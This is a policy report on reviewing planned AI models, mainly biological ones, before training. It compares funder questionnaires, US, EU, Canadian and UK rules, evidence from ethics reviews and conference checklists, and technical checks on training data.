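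Most projects of the kind CEPI funds would fall outside Canada's rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the rules to systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The rules can apply to simple rule-based software as well as AI. Systems used only for research and experimentation are exempt, because the government doesn't want to burden researchers unduly or discourage them from exploring new technology. But a team developing a system for later use in administrative decisions must plan for compliance while it is still experimenting.

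### The NHS imaging assessment

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, designed an assessment for teams that want medical images from a proposed National Medical Imaging Platform (NMIP). The UK government's *UK to pilot world-leading approach to improve ethical adoption of AI* announced a pilot in which developers would have to complete the assessment before using NHS data. The institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) sets out the process for applicants and describes itself as a sample to be improved through trials.

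It starts with what the institute calls a reflexive exercise, a meeting where the team thinks through how its project might affect people. The team spends two or three hours on a set of written prompts, and a notetaker takes another hour or two to write up the answers. The prompts cover the project's purpose, common ethical problems in health AI, the best and worst outcomes, and who might be harmed. The team ranks the possible harms by importance, urgency, difficulty and how easy they would be to detect, without adding the rankings into a total, and then considers how to reduce the harms.

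Suppose a team wants to train a model to find signs of lung disease in chest X-rays. In the best case, patients get treatment sooner. In the worst case, the model misses disease more often in one group of patients, and doctors trust it enough not to look again. If the team writes down the worst case before training, it can check whether the dataset includes enough patients from that group. Giving only a bias score from 1 to 5 would help the team much less.

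After the exercise, the team submits its answers to a data access committee, which screens the application. If the project passes, the NHS AI Lab holds a workshop where patients and members of the public discuss the project's possible effects. The developers hear the discussion, and a rapporteur appointed by the NHS writes a separate account of it. The developers revise their assessment before the committee makes its final decision.

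The rapporteur's account means the committee doesn't have to rely on the applicant's version of the criticism. In the chest X-ray example, a participant might ask what happens to patients whose hospital uses older scanners. If the team left that question out of its revised assessment, the committee would still see it in the rapporteur's account. In the Canadian scoring system, consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department could score zero on consultation and still earn the deduction, since the remaining 67 points are 87% of the maximum.

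The committee decides whether to grant access by judging the quality of the assessment along with the rest of the application. If it refuses, the team doesn't get the images. There is no published threshold, so much depends on who sits on the committee and how consistently they decide. A team with a skilled writer may also have an advantage over one with a better project.

Successful assessments go on a public NHS website with a contact for questions. Unsuccessful applicants can choose whether to publish theirs. Future applicants will therefore mostly see assessments that the committee accepted, although they might learn more about the committee's limits from a refusal that gives reasons.

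For some applicants, this assessment comes closer to a review before training than Canada's does. The institute has teams complete it when they request data, after they have an idea and before development. A team that will train a new product on the images therefore completes it before that training. Teams can also apply to test a finished product, but the assessment then comes too late to affect the original training data or architecture. Every team must revisit its assessment after two years, or sooner if the product or its users change significantly.

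A public workshop is good for finding harms that patients would experience and developers might overlook, but it is less suited to reviewing a biological AI tool that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Participants may not have the technical knowledge to judge whether the tool could do this, and discussing misuse in detail could spread information that the reviewer wants to contain. A small group of vetted experts would be a safer choice for reviewing that kind of tool, and a public discussion could be limited to its benefits and who should have access. Holding a workshop for every project would also cost a lot if most projects were as harmless as the vaccine example.

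### Sorting projects before scoring them

NTI's guidance for funders reduces the work of reviewing proposals by dividing it into steps. Funders first do a rapid screening, and proposals with low biosecurity and biosafety risk skip the detailed assessment. For the rest, the funder makes sure that the applicant addresses the risks found in the assessment. The review doesn't cover ordinary laboratory safety, so heating isolated proteins wouldn't push a project towards the top of the scale.

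CEPI could adopt the same structure with few changes to its form. The description table, the two misuse questions and the added lines on size, compute, datasets and weights could serve as the screening. The vaccine team would probably finish there, after naming its starting model. The software-only team would go on to a detailed assessment because it scored 4 for misuse by an expert, however low its other scores were. An outside evaluation or a committee meeting would then be worth the expense.

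The screening has to be reliable, because a project that passes it may get no further scrutiny. A reviewer, not just the applicant, should confirm each low rating, and an answer of "unknown" should lead to a follow-up question instead of counting as a pass. The funder could also put a few randomly chosen low-rated projects through the detailed assessment to find out how often the screening answers were wrong.

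## Which projects have to answer such questions before training?

Funders can require a team to answer a questionnaire because they can withhold money, and the US government attaches conditions to its research grants. A European Union law can apply before training ends, but only to the largest general-purpose models. Many other projects can start without having to answer questions from anyone outside the team.

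### Funders

Some funders have their own questions about AI. CEPI, for instance, requires applicants who develop AI tools to complete its risk form. NTI published *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* in January 2026 to help funders review proposals before they award money. A funder without its own form could use this guidance, though it currently offers little help with AI models.

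The first screening question is whether the research is entirely "in silico", meaning done on computers with no laboratory work. If so, NTI tells the funder to use other guidelines while its own guidance for such work is under development. NTI also excludes AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products, such as engineered organisms or synthesized sequences. It promises a separate review framework for that work, but doesn't appear to have published one as of mid-November 2026.

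The second exclusion is easy to miss because it is in the disclaimer at the front. For example, the hypothetical team that wants to make a heat-stable vaccine answers "no" to the first question because its laboratory will make 40 proteins. It also answers "no" to the second, which covers pathogens known to cause epidemics, changes that would make a biological agent more harmful, and agents whose risk is unknown. A reviewer who had skipped the disclaimer would then send the project on to the standard checks without asking about the model.

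Signatories of NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* have promised to conduct reviews. NTI suggests that these include computational research with potentially harmful applications, but the signatories don't yet have NTI's questions for assessing that research.

NTI's guidance may even steer some researchers towards computational work. NTI advises funders to ask, before paying for a risky experiment, whether a safer method would give similar information. One of its examples is a computer comparison of virus samples whose traits are already known. This advice makes sense for preventing laboratory accidents, but a researcher who follows it moves from work that the guidance covers in detail to work that it doesn't cover yet.

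Until the new framework appears, a funder could adapt the laboratory questions. NTI sets four conditions for research on agents that could cause widespread harm:

- The team will work safely, securely and responsibly.
- It has taken measures to minimize the residual risk.
- The research should bring substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan to share them fairly.
- No safer research could achieve the same benefits.

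All four would make sense for a model that predicts how viruses escape immunity. The last would be especially useful, because the applicant would have to explain why a narrower model or a less sensitive dataset wouldn't be good enough. NTI also wants applicants to have a plan for pausing work and telling the funder if they get an unexpected result with serious consequences. A team could apply that plan to a test result halfway through training.

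### The US policy of July 2026

The US government can go further than a private funder because it can attach legal penalties to a false answer. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Broadly, this means work that makes a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, and that could seriously damage society. If a project could have such an outcome, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it.

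The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including developing models and using them to design new biological agents, unless the project involves a country, institution or person on a list of "entities of concern". It applies if a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that came out of computational work, and the result would meet the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research. So a team can train a model to predict immune escape without review by the independent body, but would need that review if it also planned to make the viruses.

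Before training, a university team still has to say whether its project qualifies as dangerous or potentially dangerous research. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must check all their life sciences research against the policy's definitions of these categories, and the U.S. Government counts bioinformatics as life sciences research. Before applying for a federal grant, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the project meets either definition, and the institution must then confirm that the answer is correct.

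The question covers only research "with a biological agent", though, so a team that works only with sequence files can probably answer "no". The policy doesn't require the team to describe its training data, starting model or compute, or to say what will happen to the weights. A cautious institution might look more closely, because researchers must consider technological and informational risks as well as biological ones. The definition of serious consequences also includes an "information hazard", which a model's outputs could create.

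A team's answer provides very little information about the model, but the enforcement is much stronger than anything in CEPI's form. The independent body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. A team that deliberately gives a false answer can lose its federal research funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Grants will also include a term that makes compliance material to the government's decision to pay, which matters under the federal law on false claims.

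The definitions also leave universities unsure who must set up an internal review body. CITI Program, which provides training on research rules, points out that one part of the policy requires this of institutions whose federally funded research has gain-of-function potential, while another requires it of every institution that receives federal life sciences money. Only one of these requirements might cover a university that trains biological models but does no risky laboratory work.

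Agencies' 120-day deadline to publish guidance was 17 November 2026, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review bodies. In its list of policy changes, which has entries up to 16 November, Harvard Medical School still advised institutions to watch for the guidance.

The weak coverage of computational work predates the July policy. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop on the subject in April 2025. They explained that dual-use policies typically focused on physical laboratory work and offered little help in weighing the risks and benefits of computational studies. The July policy replaced one of those policies but didn't close this gap. Instead, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

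### American rules on planned training runs

The United States came closer to a compulsory questionnaire in 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which set the 10²³ threshold for biological models, required companies to report planned training activities as well as current ones, and to say who owned and held the weights.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Developers would have reported every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. They would then have answered the department's questions about security, model weights and testing. The rule would not have given the government the power to refuse a planned run. The department had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

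An executive order of June 2026 concerns voluntary review of AI models after training but before release, so it does not require any project to answer such questions before training.

One US rule still uses a compute threshold for biological models, but it applies to investors. According to *Outbound And Down* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, the Treasury has restricted certain American investments in Chinese AI companies since January 2025. For systems trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold for a prohibited investment is 10²⁴ operations, ten times the figure in the 2023 order. An American investor therefore has reason to ask such a company how much compute its models use. The rule serves national security and doesn't require anyone to check whether the model is safe.

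DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports on a framework proposed by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, under which companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The framework doesn't yet oblige anyone to answer.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes a duty that can begin before training. It applies to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. If a model's total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and classifies it as general-purpose AI with systemic risk.

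The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of when the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers of models this large must reserve chips well in advance, so they normally know before training ends. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission says it expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins.

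Suppose a company plans a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, training will take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold. The company must notify the Commission before the model is finished and include enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and it doesn't need the Commission's permission to start training. The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

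The EU also has a questionnaire, the Model Documentation Form, but it serves a later stage. It belongs to a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers meet the Act's documentation duties. Its fields cover many of the same topics as a questionnaire about a planned model:

- the architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs
- how the developer will distribute the model, under what licence, and for which uses
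- the main design choices in training, and the reasons for them
- where the data came from, how the developer obtained and cleaned them, and how it looked for unsuitable material
- the training time, compute and energy use

The developer must have this information ready when it puts the model on the EU market. Regulators see the parts meant for them only if they ask. The form describes a model that already exists, but a reviewer could reuse most of the fields before training by changing the tense.

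Most biological AI tools fall outside these rules. Even the largest version of Evo 2 reached only about a fifth of the compute threshold. It also might not count as general-purpose, because it generates only DNA, and the Commission's working test covers models that can generate language, or make images or video from text.

The Act doesn't apply to models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. This exemption depends on a model's purpose, however dangerous the model might be, so one that predicts immune escape can qualify as easily as one that sorts enzymes. A company can't rely on it for a model that it also sells for other uses. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market or into service.

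### How the rules treat five projects

The invented projects below show how much depends on who is paying and where the model will be sold.

| Project | What the team must answer before training | Who outside the team could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A US university wants a federal grant for a model that predicts immune escape, with no laboratory work | A written statement on whether the work is dangerous gain-of-function research | The funding agency, by refusing the grant |
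| The same university also plans to make the predicted viruses | The statement, then a full assessment of risks and benefits if the work might meet the definition | The funding agency, which must refuse if the work meets the definition |
| A US company builds the first model with its own money | Nothing under the rules described here | Nobody under these rules |
| A vaccine group asks CEPI to fund a new AI tool | CEPI's form | CEPI, by refusing the money |
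| A company plans a 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP chatbot for sale in the EU | A notification to the Commission | Nobody, since the notification isn't a request for approval |

The university and the company in the first and third rows plan the same model, and any danger it poses is the same whoever builds it. Yet the university must at least make a written statement before training, while the company can start whenever it likes.

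### Whether review should be compulsory

In August 2024, *AI and biosecurity*, by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, argued that governments shouldn't leave this to developers. Developers of biological models had recently pledged to test for dangerous capabilities before release. The paper calls such pledges important but insufficient, and draws a comparison with other hazardous research, where society doesn't rely only on scientists' promises to protect volunteers in experiments or to handle live Ebola virus safely.

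Bloomfield and colleagues give three reasons to expect voluntary assessment to fall short. Academics are under pressure to publish quickly. Developers often have little expertise in biosecurity. There is no standard way to assess the risk, so even a conscientious team may not know what to look for. Making assessment compulsory would by itself fix only the first problem, because a developer who has to fill in a form may still not understand the danger. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want an independent evaluation, run by an agency that can impose safety measures.

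They would apply this to a small group of models. A model would qualify if its developer used a very large amount of compute, such as more than 10²⁶ operations, to train it on large quantities of biological data. It would also qualify with less compute if it learned from especially sensitive data that few people can get, such as new measurements linking a virus's genes to its ability to spread. Evo 2 used only about 1/45 of that compute, so for now most models that qualify would do so because of their data. Funding would make no difference, which would remove the odd contrast between the university and the company.

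However, they propose evaluating models before release, not before training. Their comparison with experiments on people supports an earlier review, since an ethics board decides before the study begins. But they want evaluators to test what the model can do, which isn't possible until it exists. Their case against relying on volunteers applies at both stages, but doesn't show that reviewing a plan would work as well as testing a model.

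Critics of compulsory review worry that it would burden harmless projects. Bloomfield and colleagues partly agree, and warn that controls on a vast range of AI research would probably do more harm than good. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports robust oversight of laboratory research but objects that the definitions in the July 2026 policy are broad enough to hold back work on infectious diseases. A badly worded definition of a "dangerous model" could hold back harmless AI research in the same way.

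There is also evidence about delay, although it comes from laboratories. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a notice from late July 2026, confirmed that projects identified as potentially dangerous under the agency's 2025 notices would remain paused until the agency had set its own requirements. Some of those pauses may be justified, but the researchers can't get a decision until the government has finished building the process for making one. The independent body should then take up to 90 days for an ordinary review. Reviewing a university model that trains in about eight days could take more than ten times as long as training it.

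One alternative is to wait for a warning sign before adding restrictions. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 report from the US National Academies, recommends this "if-then" approach to government policy. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post about the report, praises it as more pragmatic than blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. The approach would spare many projects a pointless review. But someone must watch for the warning sign, and if developers don't have to report planned models, a regulator may learn of one only after its weights are online.

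Developers might also move their work to countries with no review. Bloomfield and colleagues take this risk seriously because inconsistent national rules have caused problems with encryption and data privacy. Of the 59 publications on biological models they examined, 58% had at least one author in the United States, as did 18 of the 20 models that used the most compute. An American rule would therefore have reached most of the biggest projects, but it could have missed up to 42% of the publications. The figures also don't show how many teams would have moved to avoid a rule. Small models are easy to train abroad, so a rule with a low threshold would probably drive away more of the projects it was meant to cover.

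Some people would rather make checks mandatory at a later stage, when someone orders DNA. Nextgov reported that technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for mandatory screening of online orders. By 13 July 2027, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School. Bloomfield and colleagues support screening but argue that a determined person could get round it, so they also want the most advanced models evaluated.

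Because many biological models are harmless, a short compulsory notice for a few projects is easier to defend than a long form for every team. Bloomfield and colleagues propose two criteria, the amount of compute and the sensitivity of the data, and a developer knows both before training. A regulator could require a notice from any team that meets either criterion, whoever funds the work, and fully review the riskiest plans. To limit delays, it could let teams begin training if they receive no reply within 30 days.

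## How good are the answers, and does the review change projects?

A compulsory questionnaire gets an answer from every team, but the answer may leave out the main risk, and a team that answers well may still build the model as planned. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly in AI research generally and in European grant proposals. None of the studies below is a controlled test comparing AI models from projects that completed a form before training with models from similar projects that did not.

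### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020, Stanford began to require an ethics review for grants from its institute for AI research. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year. The institute withheld the money until researchers completed the review, so the review covered people who would never have volunteered for one.

Applicants wrote a statement of at least a page. In the first part, they named the risks to society, particular groups and the wider world. In the second, they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explained how their own design applied them. The institute judged scientific merit first and forwarded only the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two academics then read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rated their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote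 comments, but applicants saw only the comments. The panel then either recommended the project or asked the team to respond. It could advise against funding as a last resort, but the institute made the final decision.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It sent back all six proposals for large grants and 10 of the 35 for smaller "seed" grants, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panel member wanted to veto several.

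The panel accepted very different kinds of commitment. One group planned an AI tutor, and the panel asked whether schools might use it to replace teachers. The group agreed to design the tutor assuming a teacher is in the room, which a reviewer could later check. Another group planned a sensor to detect stress at work and promised to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting, the group promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper it published, and the panel accepted. These explanations may influence other engineers, but they do little to stop an employer from misusing the sensor.

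### What the researchers said had changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and got answers from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for this figure, which is wide because the sample was small.

Interviewers from outside the review and the funding programme then asked 16 grantees what had changed. Four named a concrete change. One had rethought a project on well-being in buildings to put privacy first, although the researcher's own words were more tentative ("we might flip our whole research approach"). Another changed how the team worked with local experts. Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the review to have an effect, and five saw no change. The remaining grantee said that the panel's comments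 concerned data the team had already collected.

The 58% is therefore the share who felt an influence, and a much smaller share could identify one. Nobody checked either group's answers against the finished research. The study had no comparison group and did not measure the researchers' views on ethics beforehand. A few said they had applied because the programme included the review, so they may have been unusually receptive. The survey left out the six large grants, all of which the panel had sent back. The people who ran the review also wrote the evaluation.

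*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) is a peer-reviewed account of the review's first year, published that December. No outside evaluation appears to have followed. The review continued, and in a letter to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in research money. The letter lists how often risks came up, such as bias in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%, but not how many projects changed. In 2021, the team was arranging to ask for an update in each project's annual report, which could have supplied that number.

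The letter describes one project close to dual-use biology. A team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While writing the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use it to find poisons, and they proposed to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for help. The review changed what this team did next, but the letter doesn't say what happened to the algorithm.

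### What changed in the research itself

Better evidence of change comes from a later stage, after researchers have written a paper. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues used these records in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) to find out what authors did after a reviewer flagged their paper.

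Nishi and colleagues found 2,498 flagged submissions from 2022 to 2026, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later public versions, read each possible match, and kept 446. They then compared the two versions of each paper, but only the part the reviewer had objected to.

| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
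| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or data access | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or tests | 5 | 1% |

In only 76 of the 446 papers (17%), the authors changed the research or how they handled it. Some added safety evaluations, removed details that identified people, or changed who could get the data. In the 153 papers with new wording, the authors might have added a paragraph about possible harms, but they did not change the relevant methods and procedures.

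The 17% could be too high or too low as a measure of the flags' effect. Some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons. But a team that abandoned its project because of a flag would not have resubmitted it, and Nishi and colleagues traced a new version for only about a quarter of the rejected and withdrawn papers. Some flags also didn't call for a change. In six of the 25 cases the researchers read in detail, the practice in question was already in place before the flag.

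This 17% and Stanford's 58% can't be compared to measure how much better early review works, because the first comes from comparing papers and the second from asking people how they felt. Still, late objections achieve little because the authors have already collected the data and run most of the experiments. The Stanford grantee who had finished collecting data was in the same position. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before authors can submit a full paper.

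### What applicants miss

At Stanford, panel members raised at least one new ethical issue on 26 of the 35 seed grants. Applicants were more likely to have considered who was missing from their data than harm to particular groups. Applicants raised dual use in 10 statements, and the panel raised it in comments on eight proposals. In 14 statements, applicants mistakenly discussed matters that a separate committee already covers, such as participants' consent.

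A much larger study found a similar gap. Applicants to Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme from 2014 to 2020, completed a checklist of ethical issues in their proposals, and independent experts then made their own list. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) compared the two lists for 4,936 proposals. The experts identified 18,283 issues, more than twice the applicants' 8,002. In the physical sciences and engineering, which included information science, the experts found more than three times as many. The number of issues per proposal stayed about the same from year to year, so applicants didn't seem to be improving.

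Applicants were fairly good at spotting familiar issues, such as research on people or animals. They were worse at recognising issues involving work in non-EU countries or environmental, health and safety risks. Buljan and colleagues report the same weakness for dual use and misuse. These categories matter most for a biological AI tool.

However, the sample exaggerates how much applicants miss overall, because it includes only proposals that the experts approved with conditions. Another 3,546 proposals either raised no ethical issues or dealt with them well enough to need no conditions. Buljan and colleagues also treated the experts' list as correct without reading the proposals to check it. Some of the extra issues the experts listed may have been missing paperwork rather than dangers the applicant had overlooked.

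The study also found little follow-up. In the two training schemes, more than 99% of the conditions fell due after the grant agreement, when the funder had less leverage. The experts asked for a later ethics check on only 369 of the 4,936 projects, or about 7%. Buljan and colleagues had no data on whether the conditions changed the research.

### "Not applicable" on the NeurIPS checklist

Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, must state on a checklist whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models that have a high risk of misuse. They answer yes, no or not applicable and justify their answer. Any model in the paper already exists by then, so the answer can affect its release but not its training data.

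These justifications can vary widely within one checklist. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) compare methods for predicting the time until an event. For the checklist item on mathematical proofs, they explain that it is a benchmarking paper with no proofs, which anyone can confirm by reading it. On wider social effects, they again cite the type of study and argue that it has no direct link to harm. On safeguards, they write only "none of that applies to our paper", and on research with human participants, they write just "N/A".

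These answers may all be correct, since a comparison of statistical methods is unlikely to be used as a weapon. But some of the paper's 49 datasets are clinical, and a reader can't tell from "N/A" whether the authors thought about the patients. An applicant with a similar project would only need to add a short reason, such as "Not applicable. We will publish the code for the comparison, but no trained model and no patient records." The reviewer could check both claims at release.

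These examples come from a single paper, so they don't show how often authors dismiss the safeguards item. But they are enough to show that authors may leave out a justification even when the form has a space for one. Reviewers have to send back an unexplained "not applicable", or applicants will learn that it passes.

Software can find some weak answers before a person reads them. At the 2024 conference, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024) used an assistant built on a language model to check whether 234 volunteered papers met the checklist's standards. More than 70% of the authors who answered a survey found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. The most common problems authors reported were inaccurate feedback (20 of 52) and excessive strictness (14 of 52).

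This result is now mostly of historical interest, because language models have improved greatly since 2024. It also depended on volunteers and on what they said they would do. A larger problem is that the NeurIPS assistant could compare the answers with a finished paper, which a review before training wouldn't have. A similar assistant for planned models could flag answers that omit a dataset's version or a filter's miss rate, but it couldn't verify that a plausible answer was true.

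Applicants can use language models too to write their answers, so a fluent justification is weak evidence that they have thought about the risk. The checklist that Dening and colleagues completed requires authors to declare the use of a language model that is important to their methods, but not one that only helped with the writing.

### When reviewers disagree

Different readers can reach different decisions from the same answer, even when it is complete. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience described how his company and Microsoft had found that AI tools could alter protein sequences enough to get past some of the software that screens DNA orders. Before publishing the result, they asked experts whether the report would be dangerous.

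The experts' opinions ranged widely, and Diggans said that each person's view depended on their tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreement with an experiment, since that would have meant making the altered proteins to see whether they worked as weapons.

In contrast, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3, said the outside experts who assessed its model agreed fairly easily. He thought this might be because the company had told them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of hypothetical ones. The two accounts suggest that the wording of a question affects how much reviewers agree, but they are recollections by people whose companies arranged the reviews, and neither gave figures. Agreement also doesn't mean the experts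 were right, since a group told to ignore speculative risks may agree because it has set aside the hardest part of the problem.

Most ICLR papers had three to five reviewers, but in most of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one reviewer raised the ethical concern. The others may have disagreed or may have been reading only for technical errors. A paper could therefore avoid a flag because of who happened to review it. Bernstein and colleagues expected members of the Stanford panel to be similarly concerned about the same proposal, but had not yet tested this.

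There may also be too few people qualified to review biological AI tools. A good reviewer needs to understand AI, biosecurity and national security, a combination that Hanke and colleagues call very scarce. Some relevant intelligence is classified, so university committees and company boards usually can't see it. A university might have to choose between a biologist and a computer scientist, neither of whom can judge both the model and the virus. Having them review the project together would be better than relying on either one alone.

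### Why applicants leave things out

Applicants fill in the form to get money, data or permission. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that grant applicants have little incentive to mention negative effects, because funders tend to ask about public benefit in their criteria. This is a particular problem when a review relies on lead researchers to flag their own models or, as CEPI's form does, to score them.

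This can affect the answers even if few people lie. In early versions of the Stanford statement, applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The second part of the statement addressed this by requiring them to explain what they would do about the risk. The change is easy to copy. But an unlikely risk may need no action, so a form should let applicants make that argument with evidence.

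Some applicants drop a concession once it stops being useful. In the ICLR cases, authors often agreed with part of a reviewer's criticism while the reviewer could still raise the paper's score, then left the concession out of the paper's next version. One author told Nishi and colleagues that reviews are "mostly to filter out papers". Only three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to an interview, so this view may not be common.

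A rejected paper usually goes to new reviewers, who may not know about the earlier flag. Nishi and colleagues would require authors to disclose the flag in confidence. The same problem could arise with a planned model, because an applicant refused by one funder can reword the form and send it to another. A questionnaire should therefore ask whether any funder, committee or data custodian has refused the project or asked for changes, and what the team did in response.

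Other applicants want to answer well but don't know how. Almost none of the Stanford interviewees had been through a structured ethics review of this kind before. One engineer said it was very difficult to poke holes in one's own story, and asked for specific questions instead of a general question about what might go wrong. People also learn from experience what a committee wants to read. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues say in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (2019) that research ethics has become a "tick box" exercise for some, and argue for reviewing projects afterwards as well.

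### Getting better answers

A signed statement gives applicants a reason to be careful, especially if they could lose their grant over a false one. But signing doesn't help them notice risks they have missed, and the European figures suggest that applicants often miss risks.

Talking to the applicant can help with both problems. Follow-up questions make it harder to keep an answer vague, and a reviewer can point out a risk the applicant has missed. In the Stanford survey, everyone the panel had asked to respond said they would voluntarily submit to the review again. Among those it had passed straight away, 37% would submit again only if they had to. Everyone surveyed had passed the review by then, which probably made their opinions of it more favorable. One interviewee found the last round of questions "busy work" that wasn't going to change the research. Reviewers should stop asking questions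 once the answers can no longer affect the decision.

Examples take little effort to provide and can work well. The toxicity team found its misuse risk by using an example in Stanford's instructions. After the first year, the panel added a list of common issues with sample responses. But applicants can copy the samples, and one interviewee worried that statements would become "template-y". Form designers can reduce copying by asking for details that only the applicant could supply, such as the name of the person who will test a safeguard. Bernstein and colleagues noticed that many researchers who asked for more guidance hadn't read what was already there, so an example belongs next to the question, not in a separate manual.

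Reviewers need examples as well. Stanford gave its panel past proposals and the responses to them. Diggans wanted experts to share a vocabulary so that they don't "talk past each other". Hanke and colleagues recommend training materials, sample cases for each rating, and at least two independent reviewers per project. They also propose an anonymous registry of decisions that researchers could use to measure how often reviewers agree. If funders added to the registry what each team eventually trained and released, researchers could also count how many projects followed their approved plans.

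## What can a completed form not establish, and what checks can?

Even a careful, honest team can submit a form that turns out to be wrong. The team may have misunderstood its dataset, the model may learn to do more than anyone expected, a safeguard may fail, or the plan may change after approval. Some teams also won't be honest. Reviewers can reduce each of these risks by asking for technical assurance, which is confidence based on tests or inspection of the data, code or model rather than on the developer's word alone.

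### Whether the team used the data it named

The easiest way to check the form's answers about data is with a manifest, a list of every file in the dataset with its source, version, size and hash. A hash is a short string that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The team attaches the manifest to the form, and an inspector can later run the program on the training folder to see whether it holds the files that the reviewer approved. At half a gigabyte per second, checking a terabyte takes about 33 minutes.

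A matching hash doesn't show what is in a file. If a file labelled "bacterial genomes" contained viral ones from the start, it would pass every time. The manifest also can't show that the team trained on those files and no others. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) addresses part of this problem by using hashes to let a verifier check all or selected parts of the training afterwards. According to the paper, this only guarantees that the team used the data it provided, so someone still has to check that data for hazardous records.

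A colleague from another department can do some of that work by inspecting the code and logs. The code shows which folders the training program reads and whether the team runs its filter before or after adding synthetic data. The logs show how many tokens the model processed. If the team committed to 1 trillion on the form and the log shows 1.3 trillion, the team needs to explain the extra 300 billion. The inspection might take a day or two. The team could edit its own logs or show the inspector a different version of the code, so the inspector should also ask the computing centre for its record of the chip-hours used.

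### Research on proving what a model learned from

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. A model temporarily does better on data it has just seen, and in one of their methods the verifier looks for that effect in copies of the model saved during training.

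Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that a model that has clearly learned from the declared data may also have learned from undeclared data. Secret additions should worry a reviewer of biological models most, and they found that the earlier method couldn't reliably detect them.

In their own system, software running alongside the training records every update to the weights. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update, and a hash of the data used. The fingerprint at the end of one update must match the one at the start of the next, which makes it hard to insert an extra update between them. The software also repeats a random sample of updates to check that the results match. Afterwards, a verifier can ask whether a particular piece of data was in the training set.

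Liu and Sharma repeated 1% of the updates. They detected added, removed or substituted data almost every time, at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. They spread the changes evenly through the training, which matters because of how random sampling works. If a team falsifies *k* updates and the software repeats each update with probability *p*, the chance that it repeats at least one false update is:

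**1 − (1 − p)^k**
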